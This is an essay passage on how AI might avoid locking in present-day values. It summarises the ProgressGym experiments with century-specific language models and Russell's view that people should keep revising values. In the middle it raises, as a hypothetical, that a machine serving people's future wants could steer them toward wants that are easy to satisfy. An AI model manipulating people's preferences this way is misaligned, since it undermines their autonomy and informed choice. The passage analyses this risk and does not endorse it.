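One way to avoid preserving today's values is to teach machines how people revise them. In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make this testable. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two existing language models further on that century's texts and used the results as stand-ins for people of the time. To compare the centuries, they asked each model a set of moral questions and used its answers to represent its values as 19 numbers.

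They then gave an AI system preferences from each century in turn and set three tasks:

- In the first, the system had to keep up with each century's values as they changed.
- In the second, it had to predict the values of later centuries.
- In the third, the system and the simulated people influenced each other, and the score depended on how closely the people's values came to resemble those of later centuries.

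Some methods retrained the system on each century's preferences, while others extrapolated from the trend. For example, if support for a principle rose from 40% to 60% in a century, a straight-line forecast would give 80% for the next century, 100% for the one after, and an impossible 120% for the one after that. A trend therefore cannot continue in a straight line for long.

Extrapolation had no consistent advantage. With one standard training method, the best extrapolating system scored 29.5 on prediction and the best system that only followed scored 23.3. With another method, the two scored 31.3 and 31.7. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and far from conclusive. More than 99% of the texts were in English, and the stand-ins had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends. All of them, including the thirteenth-century one, were built from language models that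 had already learned from modern text.

A more basic difficulty is that the prediction task rewards a system for matching the values of later centuries, which are often better than earlier ones but not always. European traders carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic in the eighteenth century than in the seventeenth, so a machine that extrapolated from what people did in 1700 would have predicted more slavery rather than abolition.

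A machine might do better if it learned why people change their minds instead of which way opinion is moving. People have revised their values after learning new facts, hearing from those they had harmed, or noticing that a principle they already held applied more widely than they had thought. *ProgressGym* mentions the related possibility of AI helping people reason about moral philosophy. Someone would still have to judge whether a change of mind was an improvement.

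### Leaving the revision to people

Russell would leave that judgement to people. His machine never becomes certain of what they want, so it keeps learning from their behaviour and generally lets them overrule it. If people came to reject a practice, the machine would gradually stop supporting it.

Russell sees a difficulty here, because experience changes preferences. He asks whether a machine should serve the person someone is in 2022, the person they will be in 2035, or some average of the two. If it serves only the earlier person's preferences, it will keep acting on mistakes that the later person regrets, but if it serves whatever people come to want, it has a reason to steer them towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Russell compares this to how culture and propaganda already shape people's preferences to suit those in power.

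A designer could try to count only changes people make freely and with good information. But the machine would then need a definition of undue influence, and people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

People also have to remain able and willing to do the revising. Russell describes a possible future in which people let machines run civilisation and gradually grow feeble, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Machines that understood this danger might withhold some help and insist that people make an effort. But effort is tiring, and Russell fears that people would design machines to help them a little more than is good for them.

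Leaving moral questions to people also gives little protection if they all ask the same AI before making up their minds. In the lock-in model, it would help if the AI gave less weight to opinions it had helped to form, and if people relied more on evidence that did not come from it. British abolitionists had such evidence in the 1780s, when Olaudah Equiano and other formerly enslaved people published accounts of their experiences. Many readers had accepted slavery without hearing from anyone who had been enslaved.
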